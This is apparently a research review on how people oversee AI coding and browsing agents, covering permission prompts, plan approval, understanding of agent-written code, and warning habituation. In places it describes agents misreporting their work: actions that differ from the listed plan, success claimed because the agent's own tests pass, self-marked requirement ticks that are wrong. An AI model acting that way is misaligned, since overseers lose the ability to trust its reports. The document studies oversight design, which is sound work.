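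Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each task once with the scheduled checks and once checking only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. Most of the benefit came from early mistakes, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% for mistakes in the middle and made people 4.5% slower for late ones.

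The design favoured intermediate checks because all the runs compared contained a mistake. In a run without one, extra checks would only have added time. The simulated agent was also error-prone, and the schedules were based on a 7% to 12.5% chance of a mistake at each step. The agent's own work took up 78% of the total time, and a user at a desk might have spent that time on something else.

The study also used its checks only for steering. Participants reviewed finished steps to judge whether the work was right so far, and did not have to decide whether the next action was safe. The results are therefore good evidence that a dedicated steering check in the middle of a task can work better than one at the end, but they don't show how it compares with a permission prompt or an approved plan.

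The model minimises time and does not measure harm. It counts a mistake only as the minutes needed to find it, explain it and redo the work, so deleting the only copy of a folder counts no more than putting the wrong item in a shopping cart. Its optimal schedule could place the next check two steps after the deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors other than time, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. In their survey, 83% of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors. The experiment did not test that belief, because its planted mistakes were ones like picking the wrong ingredient in a game.

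In the model, every result is also clearly right or wrong, but this is often untrue when a user is steering an agent. In the preliminary study, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants had trouble deciding whether this was a mistake. The user could have avoided the difficulty by telling the agent beforehand whether price or location mattered more.

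### Steering outside the permission prompt

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight among the developers they interviewed:

- *A priori control* takes place before the agent has a task, when developers write standing instructions about the project and set limits on what the agent may touch.
- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent. Developers split a task into small parts, revise the agent's plan and sometimes write a piece of the code themselves as a guide.
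- *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent as it works and stepping in when necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result.

These developers did much of their steering before the agent started and rarely monitored it in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. A year later, Salerno and colleagues found more intervention; 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. But 40% also said they let it run with little active monitoring. Both findings can be true, since people can step in when they notice a problem without watching all the time.

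Several of these activities have separate controls in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe how the agent first lists the steps of its plan, which the user can edit, and starts only when the user accepts the plan. While it works, the user can pause it, type new instructions or take over its browser. A separate "action guard" asks for a yes or no before actions that the developers marked as always irreversible, such as uploading a file. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a model decides whether to ask.

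Twelve people tried the system for an hour, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices. Seven edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences. Ten changed it while the agent was working, with mixed success, even though they had agreed on a plan at the start. One complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea" and didn't adapt when they added an option.

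The controls separated steering from safety more than the participants did. Four participants wanted an option at the action guard, besides yes and no, to change the plan. Three thought it excessive to have to approve the new plan after asking for a change. The sample is small, but it suggests that people will try to steer at a safety prompt even when they have better tools for steering, perhaps because they are already paying attention when the prompt appears. Removing steering from the prompt entirely may therefore frustrate them.

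A plan can also make users overconfident about what happens later. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work and relied on it when reviewing the result. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, however, the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the action it carried out. In one case, the agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4th as the start date of a trip, but the screen showed July 9th. An agent can depart from an approved plan in the same way, so even after approving a good plan, users still need to check whether the agent followed it.

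Many users seem to rely on interruptions instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had the agent's actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for new users.

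Many of these interruptions were attempts to steer. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% they changed the requirements. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something needs redirecting. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Someone who approves each action individually can also redirect the agent at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it. The higher interruption rate might therefore reflect steering that used to happen at those prompts, rather than more steering overall. It does count against the idea that people who approve automatically have stopped paying attention.

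The data don't show whether users interrupted at the right time. Users have to notice a problem before they can interrupt, and six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. The agent can help by stopping to ask. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval before an action in only 11%. When an agent asks which approach to take, the user learns what decision it needs, and the agent learns more from the answer than it would from a refusal. This works only for choices that the agent recognises as uncertain, and the agent that used age to identify old test data might never have thought to ask.

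In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to make a coding agent learn when each developer wants to be asked. Of the 21 engineers they surveyed, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The program surrounding the model directly enforces firm limits, such as "never write to this folder", while preferences, such as "reuse existing code where possible", are added to the model's instructions when relevant. This makes a refusal less ambiguous, because the user can say whether they are setting a limit or stating a preference.

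For actions that the firm limits don't settle, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. In a demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary for the developer. Hedwig paused for the developer's approval only when the score was below 0.20. It adjusts how it scores later actions after each decision the developer makes.

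The evidence for Hedwig is thin, because Shukla and colleagues tested it on invented approval histories instead of real users and ran each setup only once on two small tasks. With a cautious developer's history, Hedwig checked in six times over 11 operations, including all four times that a separate model judged necessary. Claude Code, with the same developer's wishes written in an instruction file, made two of those four check-ins and no unnecessary ones. With a permissive developer, Hedwig checked in four times and Claude Code never did, and the separate model judged that no check-ins were necessary.

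Learning from approvals also assumes that they reflect what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that developers may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, which would train the agent to ask less often. Hedwig's score combines the developer's past decisions with signs of risk, so if a developer approved several edits because they liked the approach, Hedwig could become less likely to ask about a dangerous edit to the same files. Hedwig reduces this problem by recording how carefully the developer reviews changes and letting them withdraw trust from one part of a project. Its firm limits also stay in force no matter how often the developer clicks "approve".

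## Leaving the user with an understanding of the work

A user can stop every dangerous command and keep the agent on course, yet still be unable to explain what it built. The user might need to understand what the next action will do, such as which test files a command will delete and whether anyone can restore them. They might also need to understand how the finished work functions, including where the tests now look for their data and why. Finally, they might need to understand how the agent tends to behave, for example that it judges files by their age or that it reports success whenever its own tests pass.

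A permission prompt covers only the next action. Hossain and colleagues found that a fuller display can explain that action better, but the prompt still appears before the work is finished. A user could piece the result together from 50 prompts, but they would have to remember them all, and many of the agent's steps never produce a prompt. A prompt also doesn't show how similar requests turned out. Users learn the agent's habits from its results, which works only if they notice the bad results.

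### What people know about code an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand a program after working on it with an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses, on a five-by-five board where each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly, showed each change for them to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they did the programming themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students that a test would follow.

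The agent users finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

| Question about the student's own program | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets comes from it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
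| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The four rows average about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users. Guessing would score 50% on the question with two snippets, so agent users could barely recognise their own programs. This may partly reflect memory, since people remember lines they have typed, and a working programmer can look at the file. The question about purpose is stronger evidence of a gap in understanding, because students could see the code and agent users still did much worse. But the groups were equal at predicting the effect of a change. The researchers suggest that those questions were too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how a website behaves without learning how its code works.

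Students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, and everyone used the chatbot. The agent users started with better programs but did not do reliably better. In the researchers' statistical model, better starting code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points and weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. This breakdown is less certain than the comprehension gap, because the researchers could randomly assign the assistants but could not randomly assign comprehension.

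Agent users scored lower even though they had change reviews and summaries, so making these available isn't enough. How people review may matter more. Students could skip deciding on an edit by typing their next instruction, which accepted the edit automatically. The six who did this at least once averaged 62% on the questions, while the seven who accepted changes file by file at least once averaged 78%. But the file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a quiz before the task, 71% against 60%. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but conscientious students may both review more carefully and remember more. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average.

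This experiment compares reviewing code with writing it, so it can't show whether a separate comprehension step would work better than a combined checkpoint. The participants were students working on one small game, and the agent used GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken. A stronger agent might write clearer code, but people would also have less reason to look at it.

A smaller gap appeared when the same people worked both ways. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chatbot. The participants only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted faults in the participants' code and in a ready-made solution to the third task. People found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot,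 and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Asking for code and fitting it into a program therefore seems to teach people something about it, though less than writing it does. Those who relied most on the chatbot's code and pasted the most from the task description into their prompts took longer to find each fault.

The gap may depend on whether people would otherwise have written the code themselves. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, helped people work on an existing codebase but did not significantly change how well they understood it. Most of the code was new to them with or without Copilot, so they had less familiarity to lose.

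Understanding one program is different from learning a skill that carries over to the next. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied skill learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before, and let a randomly chosen half ask an AI assistant for help. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on a later 27-point quiz about the library. They were not significantly faster, though all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

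The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. This loss could also affect later oversight, because someone who never learns how programs in Trio fail will struggle to check an agent that uses it. But a developer can know Trio well without knowing how an agent used it in a particular project. Balepur and colleagues measured that second kind of knowledge, so the two experiments complement each other.

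### Confidence without understanding

People have some idea of how well they understand their code. In experiments by Balepur and colleagues and by Oertel and colleagues, participants who reported better understanding also tended to do better on the test. People seem to be much worse at judging whether a particular piece of work is correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with an agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two it wrote code that visibly failed the supplied checks. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

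Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they were right.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people believe they checked the work. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
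- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to check, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the code or running it with new inputs.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they find the defect and fix it.

An approval log records at most some of the behaviour. In this experiment, there was plenty of behaviour to record, since people went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in only 40 did they test something specific to the requirements. They produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised it in 30, and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects by other routes.)

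The largest loss came when people chose what to check. In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would have exposed the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. To think of that test, a person needs some understanding of how the program could go wrong. Higher self-rated Python skill was associated with better results, but experience with agents was not. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

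Some participants asked the agent to write the tests, but a user who does this still has to judge whether the tests cover what they wanted. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Position* that tests from the same AI that wrote the code are not independent evidence that the code is right.

In the experiment, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This could mean that people judge the agent mainly by its latest result and relax after a single success, even if the next task is just as likely to contain an error. However, only six people contributed to the lower figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

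A better display of the agent's work can make overconfidence worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype agent that browses the web. In the last study, 12 employees of a technology company judged whether the agent's answers to questions were correct, and half were wrong. Participants always saw the usual record of steps and screenshots. For some questions, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, along with the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

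| | Usual record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display seems to have helped people find errors faster without making them much more accurate, and it left them more confident when they missed errors. With only 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain, including the time saved.

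The display's design probably explains the false confidence. The researchers based its marks on the agent's own reasoning, so when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. In the preceding study, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is a fair reason to trust the agent in general, but the agent can still misread a page while following one.

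### Ways to build understanding

A tool can require users to do something with the code before they use it, rather than give them more to read. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven such requirements with 82 students on a data structures course. The students completed four tasks with AI-generated code, then wrote two similar programs without help. A comparison group could use the code and its explanation straight away.

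The table lists the most relevant of these techniques alongside two other results. The first is Oertel and colleagues' comparison of writing by hand with using a chatbot. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes the second, a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to code the AI has just generated.

| Aid | What the user does | Measured result |
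|---|---|---|
| Questions before use | Answers questions about parts of the code | No significant gain on later programs |
| Predicting behaviour | Works through the code and predicts its values | 54.1 on later programs, against 31.5 in the comparison group; not significant |
| Explaining each step first | Says what the next step must do, then sees the code for it | 58.3 against 31.5; not significant |
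| Guided walkthrough (Ivie) | Reads explanations beside the code | 90.2% of comprehension questions correct, against 65.0% with a chatbot |
| Writing the code | Solves the problem by hand | 88.5% of planted faults found, against 80% with a chatbot |

The student results are promising but weak. Each technique had only about ten students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The experiment also measured whether students could write similar code later, which is closer to the skill that Shen and Tamkin studied than to understanding an agent's finished work.

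Of these, questions before use are most like a quiz that a developer must pass before merging an agent's changes. Some of the students said the questions made them think about each important step, but one complained that they covered only "little bits" of the code and left the whole unclear. A quiz on an agent's work could have the same problem, so its questions would probably need to cover how the parts fit together, such as which tests will fail if someone moves the archive folder.

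Explaining each step first is similar to asking users to explain a change in their own words, except that they do so before they see the code. This technique had the highest average score, and in a follow-up with 42 students, it also brought their estimates of their own ability closer to their actual ability. More accurate self-estimates are especially relevant to approvals because Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were confident in defective code. But in the first experiment, students using the technique spent an average of 914 seconds, compared with 596 in the comparison group.

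Typing alone doesn't seem to produce understanding. Another of the seven techniques, which had students type the AI's code line by line while reading explanations, was among the slowest, and some students found it tedious. If writing part of the work helps, the benefit probably comes from deciding how to solve the problem, so a user would learn more by writing the rule that selects old test files than by copying the agent's version.

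Ivie's result is the clearest gain from an explanation. Balepur and colleagues, however, found that agent users understood little despite having summaries. The results may differ because Ivie places each explanation beside the code it describes, while users can read a summary without looking at the code. The tests also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Users can also question the AI themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, two developers had the AI write the code and then asked it to help them understand the result. They averaged 86% on the quiz and took 24 minutes on average, while four who only asked for code averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. This comparison can't establish that the questions made the difference, because it covers only six people and they chose their own approach. If the questions did make the difference, the extra understanding took about 4.5 more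 minutes.

None of these aids fits well into a permission prompt. A quiz at every command would interrupt the work dozens of times before there was a finished result to ask about. A walkthrough or a few questions at the end could cover the whole change, but by then the agent may already have deleted something.

### When understanding is worth its cost

People delegate work to save effort, and they would lose much of that benefit if they had to understand every line. Dissanayake and colleagues accept that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of using an agent. In Oertel and colleagues' interviews, 11 participants were more comfortable leaving code to an AI when the code was simple, unimportant or easy to check. One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked what the point was of learning to build something AI could build for them.

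Oertel and colleagues' averages show how strong this objection can be. Writing code by hand took 10 minutes and 10 seconds longer than using the chatbot. When people later searched for faults, they were only 30 seconds faster in the code they had written by hand. On time alone, they would have to search the code for faults about 20 times to make up the extra time spent writing it.

They also found an average of 0.34 more of the four faults in each program. If they searched the code only once, writing it by hand would be worthwhile if each missed fault meant losing more than about 28 minutes. With one fault per program instead of four, the figure would be nearly two hours. Writing by hand is therefore not worthwhile for a throwaway script, but it could be well worthwhile for a billing system, where a missed fault could overcharge thousands of customers.

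The calculation probably understates the value of understanding larger systems, because the programs were short and people searched them in the same session they produced them. Several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. But people can understand a program without writing it all by hand, and a good walkthrough could take much less than ten minutes.

How much a user needs to understand also depends on what they will do next. Someone who has to extend or repair the work without the agent, such as during an outage or on a confidential project where AI is not allowed, needs to know how it functions. So does someone who must explain it to colleagues or answer for its failures. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that leaving the final approval to a user does not make them meaningfully responsible if they can't evaluate what they are approving. A user who will delete the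 result tomorrow may need to know only that the agent's actions were safe. Someone learning to program may want to understand even trivial code. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants avoided using AI to write code for hobby projects or when learning something new.

Users often have to decide how much to understand before they know what is at stake. In the test-data clean-up, a user might reasonably skip the details because the files look disposable. But if the agent has archived the reference results that every new version must match, the tests could keep passing with nothing left to compare against, and the user would have no obvious reason to look again.

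## How the three jobs compete in one decision

Users can rarely be certain that a command is fine, so they need a sense of how much doubt justifies refusing it. The right amount of doubt is very different for safety and for steering.

### Two standards of caution

Suppose that refusing an acceptable action costs R minutes and approving a bad one costs M minutes. If the chance that the action is bad is p, approving it has an expected cost of p × M, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Refusing is better when

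p × M > (1 − p) × R

which rearranges to

p > R / (R + M)

Suppose a wrong refusal wastes one minute, because the user has to explain and the agent has to ask again. If a wrong turn wastes 20 minutes on rework, the user should refuse when the chance of one is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If a disaster, such as losing a colleague's only copy of some results, wastes 10,000 minutes (about a month of working days), the threshold for refusing is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. These times are invented, but the thresholds will be far apart whenever a disaster wastes much more time than a wrong turn.

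A user who applied the steering threshold to everything would approve a command with a 4% chance of disaster, an expected loss of 400 minutes. If they used the safety threshold instead, they would refuse almost every request, because hardly any request is 99.99% certain to be what they want. Comprehension depends on how long the user studies the request, not on a threshold, so it competes with safety and steering for time.

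An ideal reasoner could still get all this right with one click by adding up the expected losses. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the user wanted to archive the test folder and a 0.008% chance that it holds something irreplaceable. Both chances are below their thresholds, so two reviewers who each considered one risk would approve the deletion. But each risk has an expected loss of 0.8 minutes, and the total of 1.6 minutes is more than the minute lost by refusing. A single reviewer who considered both risks would therefore refuse, which is the better decision in this case.

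The case against combining therefore depends on how people behave. Few people could tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk by looking at a command, and a user who answers dozens of prompts is probably about equally suspicious of each. Research on warnings, medical scans and pay suggests several ways the three jobs could interfere with each other.

### Habits carried over from harmless prompts

People who get used to harmless notifications can become less careful with a security warning they have never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into animated and photographic versions. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a notification showing their score. Something else replaced that notification either after the first picture, before participants had seen any notifications, or after the fifteenth,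 when they had dismissed 14. For most participants, the replacement was one of four imitation Firefox security messages.

The table gives the share of people who clicked through each message, worked out from the odds that the researchers report.

| Security message | Looked like the notification? | Shown first | Shown after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
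| Install a browser extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% |

The rise for the location message is fairly strong evidence that habituation carries over. The rise for the extension message is weaker evidence, because it was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in only one direction. The results for the other two messages are too imprecise to show that a different look prevents the problem. Only about 60 people saw each message at each point, and so few saved the program that the data fit anything from a large fall in the odds to a sevenfold rise.

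Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because participants who saw a picture of a duck instead of a security message responded no faster after 14 notifications than at the start. The researchers accept that people may have become more absorbed in the task or learned where to click. For agent prompts, learning where to click could be just as harmful, since the approve button is usually in the same place.

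*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, gives better evidence that a different design helps. Its two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment found less carry-over to warnings that look different from ordinary notifications or require a different kind of response. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, had proposed testing a slider in place of a button, reasoning that people learn the action of dismissing a box as well as what the box looks like. A coding agent could similarly require the user to type a folder's name before it deletes the folder.

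An unusual design might stop working once people get used to it, but changing it repeatedly seems to help. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. The paper also describes an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. A permission prompt creates a similar situation when it shows a command to run the tests 30 times and then a command to delete a folder.

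If habituation carries over in this way, each harmless request a user approves makes them slightly more likely to approve a dangerous one in the same box. Steering questions asked there, such as whether to sort the test files by age or by name, would add to the problem. Moving those questions to a different-looking display should then help users catch more dangerous commands, even if they answer just as many questions overall.

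### Warnings that interrupt other work

A warning's timing matters as well as its appearance. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, taught 24 people which permissions a browser extension should never have, and quizzed them until they knew the list. The participants then lay in a brain scanner and accepted or rejected permission warnings. In one condition, they kept a seven-digit code in mind while they answered. In another, they picked out the code before answering the warning. In a third, they had no code to remember.

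Participants went against their training on 22.9% of warnings when they were holding the code in mind, 8.8% when they dealt with the code first, and 7.4% when they had only the warnings. Brain scans showed less activity in a region involved in recalling facts when people did both jobs at once, and those whose activity dropped most tended to have the largest increases in errors.

This comes close to a fair test of combining jobs, because the same people had about seven seconds for each warning whether they did the two jobs together or in sequence. Doing them together more than doubled the errors, while doing them in sequence was about as good as doing only one. However, remembering a random number has nothing to do with judging a permission, whereas safety and steering draw on some of the same facts, such as what is in the test folder, so thinking about one may sometimes help with the other.

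A second experiment tested the effect of timing outside the laboratory. While 856 people watched and summarised a short online video, their browser showed a message offering to remove unwanted software. When it appeared during the video, 79% ignored it, compared with 44% just after the video ended. The share was lowest while they waited for a page to load (22%) and highest while they copied a confirmation code (87%).

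These rates don't transfer directly to permission prompts, because people could ignore the browser message and keep working. An agent usually waits for an answer, so a busy user may click "approve" just to get it moving again. A programmer should therefore be more likely to miss the danger in the request to delete the test folder if it arrives while they are reading code in another window than if they are waiting for the agent. Steering could cause similar interference within the prompt itself, because the user has to keep the plan in mind while working out what the command could destroy.

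The same finding is a reason to be cautious about adding separate safety prompts, since these interrupt people too. A separate prompt in the middle of other work could be less effective than a combined one at a natural pause.

### Looking for one thing and missing another

People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules (small growths). The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

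Radiologists miss dangerous things in the same way that they miss a medically unimportant gorilla. When 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung cancer, 66% failed to notice a breast tumour nine centimetres across. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the tumour.

The follow-up complicates the case for separation. It suggests that people can look for several kinds of problem at once if they know they should, although a broader search might make them worse at finding nodules. Users could also miss other kinds of problem if a prompt covered only safety. For example, a user checking whether the test folder had a backup might not notice that the agent was about to delete the wrong year's files.

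Looking for one specific thing seems to help people find it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, or 35%. Two radiologists who knew to look for that type of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients, or 7.5%. Because all the patients had lesions, the study can't show how many false alarms the more focused search would produce. Code review is a closer parallel to agent prompts, because researchers can ask some reviewers to focus on security.

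Hults and colleagues also warn against applying the term too widely. They found that most of the medical studies they reviewed did not clearly demonstrate inattentional blindness, which requires the missed object to be completely unexpected. If people know that something might appear, they give it some attention, and a miss may have a different cause. Most users of coding agents know that a command can be dangerous, unlike a radiologist, who has no reason to expect a gorilla. But a user who sees the prompt as a question about the code might not be looking for danger at that moment, and a prompt that asked "Does anyone else need these files?" could remind them to look for it.

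### Minor alerts alongside severe ones

Hospital prescribing software has long given doctors both minor and severe warnings about drugs that might interact. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose system displayed alerts differently according to severity, and 34% at the hospital whose system did not.

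We can learn little about attention from the 100% figure, because the first hospital used hard stops for the most severe alerts, so doctors couldn't just click past them. The figures for moderately severe alerts are more informative. Doctors accepted 29% of them at the hospital that separated alerts by severity and 10% at the other. We would expect this gap if mixing alerts makes people take the important ones less seriously, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

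More forceful alerts stop more prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes another hospital's system, in which mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. A severity rating alone may achieve much less. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts rated very severe. Many of those overrides were probably reasonable, since pharmacists recommended something to the prescriber in only 3.2% of the ones they reviewed. Ignoring severe alerts is partly sensible if most of them don't apply to the patient.

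Removing less severe alerts can also do little to raise acceptance of the rest. A hospital in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) looked at orders that produced a single alert. Over five months, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, but the share that staff accepted rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%. Even that rise might not reflect greater attention, because staff may always have accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones. Acceptance of alerts about repeated prescriptions stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

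The researchers considered only alerts that appeared alone because the software put several kinds of alert in one window, in the same font and colour. A doctor could either override them all or erase the order. If a window warned of both an allergy and an interaction and the doctor erased the order, nobody could tell which warning had led them to do so. The records of a combined checkpoint likewise don't show why a user refused.

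For agents, the hospital evidence supports hard stops for the few actions that hardly anyone has a good reason to approve. It gives weaker support to the idea that users will read dangerous requests carefully once the minor ones are gone. The accuracy of the warnings probably matters more than how many there are, since users who find that most "dangerous" prompts are harmless will learn to dismiss them too.

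### Why finishing the task takes priority

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered a different kind of explanation in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Their model concerns a worker with several duties and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. In a simple version, a programmer divides their effort between finishing the task, f, and checking for danger, s. The programmer earns a reward of *a* for each unit of effort on finishing and *b* for each unit on checking, and effort has a cost C that depends only on the total:

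payoff = a·f + b·s − C(f + s)

Moving one unit of effort from checking to finishing changes the payoff by *a* − *b* and leaves total effort unchanged. If *a* is larger than *b*, the programmer does best by putting all their effort into finishing, even if the employer would gain more from checking. In practice, the first few seconds of checking are probably the most valuable, so the programmer might still do a little, but they would still shift effort toward finishing.

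With permission prompts, *b* is likely to be small because good checking is hard to see. If a programmer refuses a request to delete the test folder and saves a colleague's results, nothing happens, and the refusal may look like a needless delay. If they approve without reading, usually nothing happens either, so an employer who rewarded programmers for having no accidents would mostly be rewarding luck. The benefits of understanding the code may take months to appear, but everyone can see by the end of the day whether the clean-up is finished. Good steering is easier to see than good safety checks or understanding, because a wrong approach often shows up in the result.

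This could explain why users approve so quickly even if they aren't tired or confused. It also predicts that rewarding speed will lower refusal rates even if the prompt stays the same. The Batman experiment had a similar structure, because each wrongly sorted picture appeared to cost participants five cents, while clicking through a security message cost them nothing. Those stakes were the same for everyone, so they can't explain why people became less careful after 14 notifications. But the stakes could have made everyone less careful than at home.

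Two remedies follow from Holmström and Milgrom's model. The employer can weaken the reward for the visible duty, for example by relaxing deadlines on risky work, or can give the duties to different workers and judge each by their own results. The separate reviewer agent that OpenAI argues for, which is under no pressure to finish the task, resembles the second remedy. Splitting one prompt into two for the same programmer would leave *a* and *b* unchanged, so it might achieve little.

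The model fits a company better than a person working on their own files. An employee who deletes a shared database may not bear the full loss, but someone who deletes their own photographs does. If that person approves without reading, the reason is more likely to be habit, or underestimating a rare risk, than a mismatch between their interests and someone else's. The model also assumes that people choose how to divide their effort, but habituation can weaken a response without any choice.

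### From warnings and scans to agent prompts

All this evidence comes from settings that differ from agent approval in important ways. A browser warning usually covers a single risk, and a radiologist does not have to decide whether a scan follows an agreed plan. Doctors know much more about drugs than many users know about shell commands. The effects may well go in the same direction for agents, but there is little reason to expect them to be the same size. For example, this evidence does not justify predicting that a distinctive prompt will cut approvals of dangerous commands from 46% to 25%.

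Much of the evidence also supports changes that would not require separate mechanisms. The same harness could show destructive requests in a different layout, ask the user to type a folder's name, wait for a pause in their work where possible, and state what the command could destroy. These changes would take little work, and they could bring some of the benefits of separation while keeping a single place to approve actions.

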